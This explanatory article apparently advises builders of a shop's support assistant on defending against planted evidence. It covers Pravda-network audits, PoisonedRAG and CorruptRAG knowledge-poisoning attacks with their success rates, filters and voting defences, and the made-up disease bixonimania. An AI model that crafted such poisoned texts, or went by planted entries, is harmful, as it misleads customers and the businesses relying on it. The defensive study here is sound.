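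Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the grooming worked. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on false Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda warned readers in some way, although about a third presented the Pravda version as one side of a conflict between reports.

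Their main argument against grooming is that the Pravda sites came up only for narrow questions. If the network had groomed the models, its pages should have appeared across many kinds of question. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories, for instance about laboratories in Armenia. Where major news outlets had debunked a claim, the chatbots had better pages to use. The network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not other outlets cover the subject, which the researchers take as a sign that it was not targeting subjects with little other coverage.

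They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The first two criticisms look fair. The third seems to conflict with the figures in The Decoder, which list the debunking answers separately.

The case for data voids also has weaknesses. Only three of the 13 questions concerned broad, widely debunked claims, so the contrast between broad and narrow questions depends on them. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and accept that someone could target a void on purpose. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, an article written a few months after the audit, describes such gaps as what propagandists exploit. The two sides therefore disagree more about intention and scale than about where chatbots go wrong.

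For the shop's assistant, intention makes little difference. A question about one shop's return period is as narrow as the questions that brought up the Pravda sites, so a false page about it will face little competition. The citations also came in response to questions that matched the details of a planted story. A customer who has published a page can word the dispute to match it, so it makes sense for the assistant to run at least one query without the customer's phrases.

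Newer tests have not settled the dispute. The British think tank Demos tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group under EU and US sanctions. The models gave 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report on the study, 16.6% of the answers used the group's material in ways that could spread it, 30.9% discussed the claims without revealing where they came from, and 52% rejected them. The models included the older GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, and OpenAI replied that its model was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT. The German broadcaster NDR found much less in its own test, in which chatbots named Pravda as a source for two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

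The Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested more recent models. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) examines Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news barely covers.

| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
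| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, three of them on widely debunked claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from a sanctioned group | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen for their lack of coverage | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones and each team chose its own models and scoring. Even so, the highest rate comes from the test that targeted data voids, as expected if the gap explanation is right. Claude's success with the hot dog article proves little, since a later Claude model repeated unreliable claims in most of its answers to GDI's questions.

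GDI suggests it might help to keep a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states and have assistants exclude them. Such a list could work against a network that has been publishing for years, but it would not contain a page that a customer put up last week.

### The value of a page that confirms the claim

A page the assistant finds has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. Suppose when the shop's return period really is 90 days, a search finds a page confirming it 80% of the time. When the period is 30 days, a search still finds a page listing 90 days in 2% of cases, because of honest mistakes such as expired offers. If nobody could plant a page, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.02, or 40, and one confirming page would raise the probability of 90 days from 2% to 45%.

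Now suppose there is also a 0.18 probability that somebody has planted such a page if the claim is false. The ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.20, or 4, and the probability that the claim is true rises only to 7.5%. The table adds two other values.

| Probability of a planted page if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 90 days after finding a page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 29% |
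| 0.18 | 4 | 7.5% |
| 0.78 | 1 | 2% |

Even a planting rate of 2% halves the ratio, because honest mistakes are so rare in this example that planting at that rate doubles the chance of finding a page for a false offer. Incomplete coverage also weakens the evidence. If only 30% of this shop's true offers reach the web and the planting rate is 18%, the ratio is 1.5, and finding a page raises the probability from 2% to just 3%.

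These numbers are illustrative, and a builder will find it harder to estimate how often pages are planted than how often emails are forged. A forged email usually supports one customer's claim about one order, but a planted page stays on the web and can help everyone who later disputes the same rule. The price of a single coat is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody would plant a page. Honest customers may also read the page and quote it in good faith, so a customer's apparent sincerity is weak evidence that the page is genuine.

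The assistant should still search even though pages can be planted, because finding no page is also evidence. With the planting rate at 0.18, that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, which lowers the probability of 90 days from 2% to about 0.5%.

### Checks on a page the assistant has found

The page's date is the easiest thing to check. Germain's article influenced answers within a day, so a page that appeared shortly before the customer's first message deserves as much suspicion as one that appeared after it. It is often better to compare the page's date with the date of purchase, since few people would prepare a false page before buying the coat. The page's owner chose the date printed on it, so the assistant needs a date from another source, such as the day a search engine first recorded the page or the earliest copy in the Wayback Machine. An archived copy would also reveal later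 additions, like Germain's sentence about satire.

Suppose that in the coat example, independent evidence dates the page to before the purchase for 70 of every 100 true claims, and to after it for another 10. Suppose also that pages containing honest mistakes all date from before the purchase, and that the 0.18 probability of planting is made up of 0.03 for pages planted before the purchase and 0.15 for pages planted after it.

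| Independent date of the page | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 4 | 7.5% |
| Before the purchase | 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 | 22% |
| After the purchase | 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.67 | 1.3% |

A late page counts only slightly against the customer, because shops do announce extensions late. If no independent date exists, the assistant should leave the ratio at 4, because archives miss many small sites and the shop's real announcement may be on one of them.

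The assistant should also find out who controls the site and whether that person gains from the claim. Germain's site was openly his own, and a reader who opened it would have seen that the winner had written the ranking. He told Scientific American that people used to notice such things when a search engine sent them to the page. An AI summary leaves out that clue unless the assistant looks for it. The assistant can also look up the domain's registration date, even if the register hides the owner's name. It should be careful with large platforms, because strangers can publish under the familiar address of a well-known forum or free blogging service.

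If the page is on the shop's own domain, in a part that only staff can edit, the planting rate is close to zero and the probability returns to 45%. The remaining doubt comes from honest mistakes, and reading the page's terms can remove most of that doubt. The help wiki deserves less trust, because false entries there can mislead in much the same way as planted web pages.

A search for the opposite claim takes one more query. After finding a page that gives the return period as 90 days, the assistant can search for the shop's name with "30 days" and then for "return period" alone. In Shah and Ozgur's example, one further search would have shown GPT-4o three articles with the right figure. But GPT-5 read true articles and still failed, so making the model search is not enough. Shah and Ozgur point out that software can enforce a procedure on an assistant, whereas people have to remember their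 own checklists. The software could, for instance, reject an answer until the model has listed each figure it found, with the page and its owner. They have not tested such a procedure. Counting the pages on each side is a poor guide, because one false source can spread to many pages, as happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

The most reliable check is to go to the body responsible for the fact, such as a medicines regulator for a drug's known side effects or a legislature for its laws. Germain advises people to find the original source for anything that affects their health or money. His championship would have failed this check, because a real contest has an organiser, results and probably some local reports, and a search for those would have led only to his article.

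In the coat dispute, that body is the shop, so the assistant only has to ask the shop's staff or check its current returns page to find out whether the 30-day policy is out of date. If the shop confirms 90 days, the customer was right, and it no longer matters that the page they cited was on an unfamiliar site with no history.

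## Searching a document collection that others can write to

The assistant also searches the shop's own files, including the help wiki that customers can edit. A customer can plant evidence there without having a website or appearing in search engine results. One entry that the assistant's search picks up may be enough.

### Why a large collection gives little protection

Most assistants search a collection by meaning as well as by exact words. Software cuts the files into short passages, perhaps 100 words each, and a model called an encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the encoder converts it too, and the software ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. The language model reads only the closest few, often five, before it answers. Developers call this retrieval-augmented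 generation, or RAG.

If the five nearest passages are all false, the model reads only false passages, whether the collection holds a hundred genuine ones or eight million.

A false passage works only if it ranks among the passages nearest to the question and leads the model to the false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In their tests, texts that the search nearly always found but that made no false claim produced the false answer at most 6% of the time. Plain false statements, written without regard to the search, did much better. For one set of questions, the search found about half of them and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time. For another, the search found nearly all of them and the model gave the false answer 100% of the time. So a customer may need no technical skill, since any entry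 about the return period is likely to rank high when somebody asks about it.

### Five false texts among millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose collections hold 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts respectively. They had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each question, then put five false texts in the collection to support it. They assumed the attacker could not read the collection or send questions to the model.

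The tests covered PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Depending on the model and the question set, 88% to 99% of responses contained the false answer. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering did better, but still gave the false answer for 52% to 72% of questions.

The false texts had almost no effect on answers to other questions. The researchers asked 1,000 of these, and none of the answers changed. A shop that tests its assistant on a list of common questions could therefore miss a false entry about returns, unless the list includes the question that entry targets.

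None of the four defences tested was sufficient. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because the five false texts all differed. Checking for unnatural wording also failed, because a language model had written the texts fluently. Having the model read 50 passages instead of five helped more, but it still gave the false answer 41% of the time on HotpotQA, when about one in ten of those passages was false.

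### One false text

PoisonedRAG works best when the false texts outnumber the true ones, but adding five texts about one question is conspicuous. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested CorruptRAG, an attack that adds only one false text per question and presents the true answer as out of date. Across four OpenAI models and the same three question sets, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text.

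A customer using the CorruptRAG attack could mislead the assistant with a single edit, even if the assistant also reads the correct policy. Adding more correct texts also helps less against CorruptRAG than against the PoisonedRAG attack. On the Natural Questions dataset, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to pick out the malicious texts. It caught 95% of the texts that contained injected instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's false texts and wrongly flagged 20% of genuine ones, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that a text was genuine. The usual rules against injection don't cover false texts like these either.

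### Newer models

Both studies used models that are now old. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) repeated the one-text versions of both attacks on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table shows how often the response contained the false answer, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, 2025 test | PoisonedRAG, 2026 test | CorruptRAG, 2025 test | CorruptRAG, 2026 test |
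|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 51% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 34% | 87% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | not tested | 47% | not tested | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 54% | not tested | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 41% | not tested | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | not tested | 43% | not tested | 52% |

The newer test found lower rates on the same two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. This may be partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly without a false text, which removed the easiest targets. One false text still changed most of GPT-5.5's answers, so the main finding holds. Newer models were not reliably safer, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 gave CorruptRAG's false answer far more often than GPT-4o did. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

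These percentages probably overstate how often the models endorsed the false answer. All three studies counted a success whenever that answer appeared in the response, so an assistant that wrote "the wiki gives 90 days, but the policy gives 30" would count as fooled. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much this matters on Llama 3, an older open model. With one false text per question on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses contained the false answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine. Zou and colleagues checked some of their results by hand and found a smaller difference, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4. They had used five false texts per question, which left the model little true text to compare them with.

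### Filtering suspicious texts

A filter can remove suspicious passages after retrieval, before the model reads them. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues propose one called FilterRAG in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone, then measures how densely the passage repeats words from the question and that answer. False texts written to target one question tend to score high, and the filter discards any passage above a set threshold.

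Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o, the filter reduced false answers from 86% to 3% and raised correct answers from 12% to 77%, compared with 83% when the collection contained no false texts. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, halving the filter's threshold reduced false answers from 9% to 5% but also lowered correct ones from 84% to 62%, because the filter then discarded many genuine texts. A help page that repeats a customer's question in its heading and answers it in one line would probably look suspicious too.

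Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG only against PoisonedRAG, with exactly half of the retrieved texts false. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give a reason to doubt such results. Many published tests use false texts with an obvious surface feature left by the way researchers made them, and a filter can score well by detecting that feature. When they removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's texts, the share of false texts missed by RAGuard, another published filter, rose from 19% to 76%, although the search still found 93% of the altered texts. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used texts with this feature and five used texts with a different telltale feature. They could not determine which kind FilterRAG's evaluation used.

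Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report what share of genuine texts their recommended settings wrongly removed. Kumar and Sahaym measured this share for several filters. RAGuard removed about 10% of genuine texts, the first stage of a defence called TrustRAG removed 24%, and a method that looks for contradictions between texts removed 42%. A contradiction filter would be a poor choice for the shop, because a real notice extending the period to 90 days contradicts the standard policy and could be removed.

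The customer may also change only a "30" to a "90" in the wiki. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that such single-value edits remain hard to detect. The sentence around the figure is genuine, so a filter that checks the wording finds nothing suspicious.

### Answering from each text separately

Another defence, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers by voting. A false passage that calls the true answer outdated therefore cannot influence how the model reads the other groups. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared RobustRAG with four other defences. The table shows how often CorruptRAG's false answer still appeared, averaged over the three question sets.

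| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 77% | 84% | 52% |
| Rewording the question | 66% | 74% | 82% | 49% |
| Instructions to be sceptical of the texts | 62% | 29% | 24% | 14% |
| Removing texts that don't fit (TrustRAG) | 58% | 61% | 72% | 36% |
| Weighing texts against the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 35% | 65% | 6% | 49% |
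| Separate answers and a vote (RobustRAG) | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |

RobustRAG was the most consistent, but its advantage may not carry over to the shop. The vote works when most of the passages are genuine. If the search finds the official returns page and one false wiki entry, the vote is tied, and a customer who adds a second false entry wins it. Dahal and Xiong tested a defence adapted from RobustRAG on Natural Questions. With one false text, it cut the share of responses that endorsed the false answer from 42% to 20%, but with five false texts, more than half endorsed it. The assistant would have to establish whether the texts have separate origins before giving each one a vote.

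AstuteRAG's 6% with GPT-5.2 is even less likely to carry over, because the test questions concern public facts that the model may know from training, unlike one shop's return period.

Sceptical instructions did little for the small Llama model but worked well on the newer models. Dahal and Xiong found that a similar warning raised Llama 3's endorsement of the false answer on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%. Builders should therefore test such instructions on the model they use before relying on them.

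The figures in the table also don't show how often a defence makes the model refuse to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out that a defence can score well this way, because a refusal doesn't count as a false answer. The tests also didn't include genuine updates, such as a notice that the shop has extended its returns period. An assistant that has learned to distrust any text calling another one outdated would reject that notice too.

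*RAG Security Bench*, a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, found that combining defences worked better than using single ones but left some risk, according to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026).

### Write permissions and separate stores

The tests of filters and voting all assumed that a false text was already in the collection. The shop can often prevent that by limiting who may write to its files. If only staff can edit the pages that the assistant searches for policy questions, a customer cannot plant an entry there without a staff account. Limiting write access makes a planted entry less likely whatever its wording, while a filter has to recognise each false text. None of the tests measured how much write permissions help.

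The shop can keep the wiki open to customers. Their advice on washing a wool coat may be useful, and nobody gains much by falsifying it. The assistant can search the wiki for questions like that and only the staff's pages for questions about refunds, prices and warranties. Alternatively, staff can approve customers' edits before the search includes them, although a busy employee may approve a changed figure without checking it.

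Customers can also add to a collection without opening the wiki. If a customer attaches a forged letter to a support request and the shop's software stores attachments in the folder the assistant searches, the letter becomes one of the shop's own files. The next customer who asks about returns may get an answer based on it. Past support conversations carry the same risk because they contain customers' claims that the return period is 90 days, and perhaps a reply in which the assistant wrongly accepted one. If the shop adds these conversations to the collection, one wrongly granted refund can become a precedent for later ones.

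Uploads should therefore go into a separate store, linked to the customer who supplied them. The assistant can read them as supplied evidence in that customer's dispute. The software should never return them as official records or show them to other customers. Even strict separation doesn't guarantee that the official store is correct, because staff make mistakes, forget to remove old offers, and sometimes lose control of their accounts.

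### What an edit history adds

If customers can still write to the collection, the assistant needs to know who added a text and when. Suppose a customer asks about the coat at 10:00 and learns that the period is 30 days. At 10:20 somebody changes the figure in the wiki from 30 to 90, and at 10:25 the customer tells the assistant to check the wiki. An assistant that receives only the text finds 90 days under the shop's name, but one that also receives the edit history can see that the figure was 30 until five minutes earlier.

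The timing of the wiki entry matters because the assistant's refusal gives the customer both a reason to change the wiki and the exact figure to change. An entry written before the refusal can't be a response to it. If the period really is 90 days, the entry would usually have been there already, since the shop's rules don't depend on this dispute.

Invented but plausible figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that when the period really is 90 days, the assistant finds a wiki entry saying so 60% of the time. Staff wrote the entry in 40% of all cases, a customer wrote it before the dispute in 17%, and a customer wrote it after the dispute began in 3%. When the period is really 30 days, the assistant finds an entry saying 90 days 20% of the time, and the corresponding figures are 1%, 4% and 15%.

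| What the history shows about the entry | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| No history available | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 6% |
| Staff wrote it | 0.40 / 0.01 = 40 | 45% |
| A customer wrote it before the dispute | 0.17 / 0.04 = 4.25 | 8% |
| A customer wrote it after the dispute began | 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2 | 0.4% |

Without the history, the assistant has to give all these entries the same weight, too little for the staff's entry and too much for the late one, so the history also protects customers who are right.

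The last row depends on what honest customers do after a refusal. Some may be annoyed enough to correct a wiki page that really is out of date. If they did this as often as dishonest customers falsify one, the ratio would rise to 1, which is still much lower than the ratio for an early entry.

### Getting the history to the assistant

Many wikis already keep an edit history, but software that splits pages into passages for search may keep only the text. The developer has to attach the editor's role, the time of the change and the previous wording to each passage.

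This information must come from the wiki's software and never from the text of the entry, where a customer can type "updated by staff in March." Kumar and Sahaym use a similar rule in their model of a secure system. The software links each document to a source when it enters the collection, and the filter ignores anything written in the document about itself. They warn that this only establishes where documents came from and does not detect false ones.

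The edit history should cover each sentence instead of the whole page. If a customer changes the return period on Monday and an employee corrects a spelling mistake further down on Tuesday, a label with only the page's latest edit would attribute both changes to the employee. The assistant should also date the dispute from the customer's first contact about the order, which the shop's order records can supply, because a customer can close the chat, edit the wiki and open a new chat.

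For policy questions, the software can search the wiki as it stood on the day of the purchase, plus any later changes by staff. This excludes every customer edit made since the sale, without anyone having to judge motives. It also finds the more relevant terms, because the customer's rights usually depend on those in force at the sale. An entry planted before the purchase would still be included, so the assistant should give customers' entries less weight than staff pages.

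A late edit does not prove that this customer made it, since a friend or another customer with the same complaint could have. Whatever the assistant decides about the coat, it should report the change to staff, who can check the figure and restore it if it is wrong. Otherwise the next customer may rely on the 90 days in good faith.

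## Finding out whether several sources are really one

Suppose the assistant's search finds three web pages that give the shop's return period as 90 days, and each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the odds that the period is 90 days start at 1 to 49, three independent pages multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to 57%. If one person wrote all three pages, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability is 7.5%.

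A second page adds weight only if it could have contradicted the first. If the first page gives the period in a shop's policy as 90 days when it is really 30, someone who checked the policy would have written 30, but someone who copied the page would have written 90. A copy repeats the claim whether it is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Often the assistant can't tell whether a page is a copy, but it can allow for the chance. In the earlier example, a search found a confirming page 80% of the time when the period was 90 days and 20% of the time when it was 30. Let *c* be the chance that a further page merely copies the first. Then

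ratio of each further page = (*c* + 0.8 × (1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*))

| Chance *c* that each further page is a copy | Ratio of each further page | Ratio of all three pages | Probability of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 18 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 4.5 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.5% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the combined ratio nearly in half. A page can also be partly independent. If a local reporter read about the 90 days on a blog and phoned the shop before printing the figure, the shop could have corrected it, so the newspaper's page adds weight.

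Different kinds of evidence can also come from the same person. In the coat dispute, the customer's email had a ratio of 5, a web page 4 and a wiki entry without an edit history 3. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 60 and a probability of 55%. But a customer who forged the email may also have planted the page and edited the wiki. Suppose everyone who forges an email also does the other two. Then about 8% of false claims arrive with all three items, compared with 24% of true ones (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6), so the ratio is about 3 and the probability about 6%. The three items together are then weaker evidence than the email alone, because few honest customers have all three, while every forger does. Real forgers vary in how much trouble they take, so the right figure is between 6% and 55%.

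The shop's own figure needs the same check. If staff wrote "30 days" once and pasted it into the returns page, the list of common questions and the assistant's instructions, a change in policy would make all three out of date at once. Finding the figure in all three places is then no stronger evidence than finding it in one.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into chatbots' answers, as she told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an episode of a Scientific American podcast. She also made up a university and a lead author, because she expected AI systems to value academic sources.

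In early 2024 the team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are studies posted online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It described software that recognised the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and described a trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes.

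Chatbots repeated the claim almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024 that Chris Stokel-Walker had reported in a feature for Nature. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked only about eyelid colour and blue light. The first preprint appeared four days before the end of that month, so some of these answers may have come from the blog posts alone.

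When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Her planted pages, like those in the searches described earlier, had the most influence on questions that closely matched them.

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus in November 2024. It reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at an Indian hospital. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the article cited the invented research on bixonimania and presented the disease as an emerging condition. She believes this made chatbots treat the disease as more real, though she did not describe measuring the effect.

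The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and notes that the article's authors disagree with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the server's notice, describes the preprint's content as fabricated.

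Anybody who read the preprints would have had many reasons to stop:

- The results of the first include the remark that "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The second describes its participants as "made-up individuals".
- Both list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a cartoon villain, as a funder "for its work in advanced trickery", along with the University of Fellowship of the Ring.
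- The first thanks Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.
- The second has "r-BS design" in its title. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser".
- The second reports results for people with skin types Q and Z. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, runs from I to VI.
- Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.
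- The first marks one of its references as fictional. It leads to a post on Medium.
- The second cites two papers from 2023 with bixonimania in their titles, although the team only started publishing about the disease in 2024.

The abstracts leave out the plainest of these warnings. The first preprint's abstract gives the 92% accuracy and a rate of one case in 90,000 people and contains no jokes, and the only clue in the second's is the odd skin types. An assistant or a hurried researcher who never opened the full text could therefore have missed every explicit admission.

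By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. An assistant that started at 2% and gave each source a likelihood ratio of 4 would have reached 95%. But all five sources traced back to one team, which had invented the disease. The journal article came from hospital doctors who had examined real patients, but none of those patients could have had the disease, so the doctors must have taken its name from the literature. They were not testing whether bixonimania exists, so their article could not have contradicted the preprints on that point.

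### What models do with repeated reports

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether language models tell a repeated report from a new one. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is or what a schedule contains. Messengers pass on the reports, and the text makes clear which original record each report came from.

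In one set of comparisons, the researchers changed the reports for one side in steps. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same report, and finally gave that speaker a report from a separate original record. The table shows how many percentage points each step shifted the models' choices on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

| Model | Same report repeated | Same report from another speaker | Second report has its own origin |
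|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.0 | −0.4 | 8.8 |

The first two steps add no evidence, so a model that counted origins would have figures near zero in the first two columns and a large one in the third. GPT-5.4 came closest to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17 points when it was only shown the same report again. In a separate test it had correctly answered 97% of the questions about which record a message came from, so it could generally recognise the origin, but repetition still influenced its choice. GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points in the opposite direction after a repetition, which is also a mistake if the repeated report is no worse than before.

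A model's behaviour in one test setup is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, as well as whether the reports had separate origins. Separate origins moved GPT-5.4 by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7, because GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record almost every time.

None of the disputes in these tests had a right answer, so the figures measure influence, not accuracy. The models could also see each report's origin, which an assistant reading three web pages usually cannot.

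The researchers then tried to change this behaviour in three open Qwen models by adding material to the prompt. In the two larger models, arranging the facts by source and origin instead of restating them in prose raised the effect of a separate origin by 9.4 and 10.6 points. In the smallest, adding a general rule for weighing evidence to that arrangement raised the effect from 36 to 58 points. The same rule mainly made the larger two rely more on the sources' past accuracy. All three still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter. A shop could therefore try having its software list each report's origin with a rule for using it, but it would have to measure the result on its own model.

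Models can also favour a weak source over a strong one when the weak source repeats itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how adding the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

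The researchers then set one government source against social media in three ways. Showing the same account's table twice shifted the models' preference by 30.0 points on average, and showing the table twice under two different accounts shifted it by 33.9 points. In both cases, all 13 models then favoured the social media version. Naming both accounts above a single table shifted the preference by only 6.2 points, and the models kept to the government's answer. Seeing the text twice caused the larger shifts, and it made little difference whether the text came from one account or two. The models also favoured the repeated table when it had no source at all.

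An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answers with a repeated table as it had originally given without one. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when government and social media sources disagreed. It also made the model treat two accounts in separate tables more like two accounts above one table. Schuster and colleagues did not test a second source with its own evidence, so it is unclear whether the trained model would also undervalue real confirmation.

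The two studies differ on how strongly repetition affects models. It barely affected Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in the first study, while every open model in the second changed sides. The second study used older models and repeated whole tables word for word, while the first stated where each report came from. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A developer whose assistant receives the same passage from several pages should expect results closer to the second study's.

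Software can delete identical passages before the model reads them. This would have been enough in Schuster and colleagues' simple setting, but it did nothing against the false texts in Zou and colleagues' tests. Removing copies that differ in wording requires finding out where each one came from.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

The assistant, or the software around it, can start by following each page's citations back to where the claim first appeared. On every page that gives 90 days, it looks for a link, a named source or a phrase such as "according to", then opens that source and repeats the search. It stops at a page whose author claims to know the fact directly, or at a reference that leads nowhere. For bixonimania, the journal article led to a preprint, which led to a blog post and to papers that a search of a medical index should fail to find. An assistant that reached the end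 would have found no doctor who had ever seen a case.

Whether the original source has been withdrawn also matters. Crossref and PubMed record many retractions, but the pages that copied a retracted article stay as they were, so a claim can lose its only support and still appear on dozens of sites.

Many pages cite no sources, so the assistant has to compare their wording and dates. Shared mistakes can reveal copying, whereas agreement on the 90 days doesn't, since every accurate page would give that figure if the claim were true. Suppose one page in 100 about the shop misspells the name of its street. Both pages will have the misspelling in one out of 10,000 independent pairs, but in one out of 100 pairs where one page is a faithful copy of the other, so finding it on both multiplies the odds of copying by 100. If the assistant began with a 25% chance that the second page was a copy, the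 chance is now 97%, and the second page's ratio falls from 2.1 to about 1.02.

Different wording is weak evidence that pages are independent, because a language model can rewrite a page in seconds. Independent dates for the pages help more, since the earliest page is most likely the origin. Several pages that appeared in the same week may come from one campaign, but a real announcement by the shop would produce the same burst, so the assistant should check what happened that week before drawing a conclusion.

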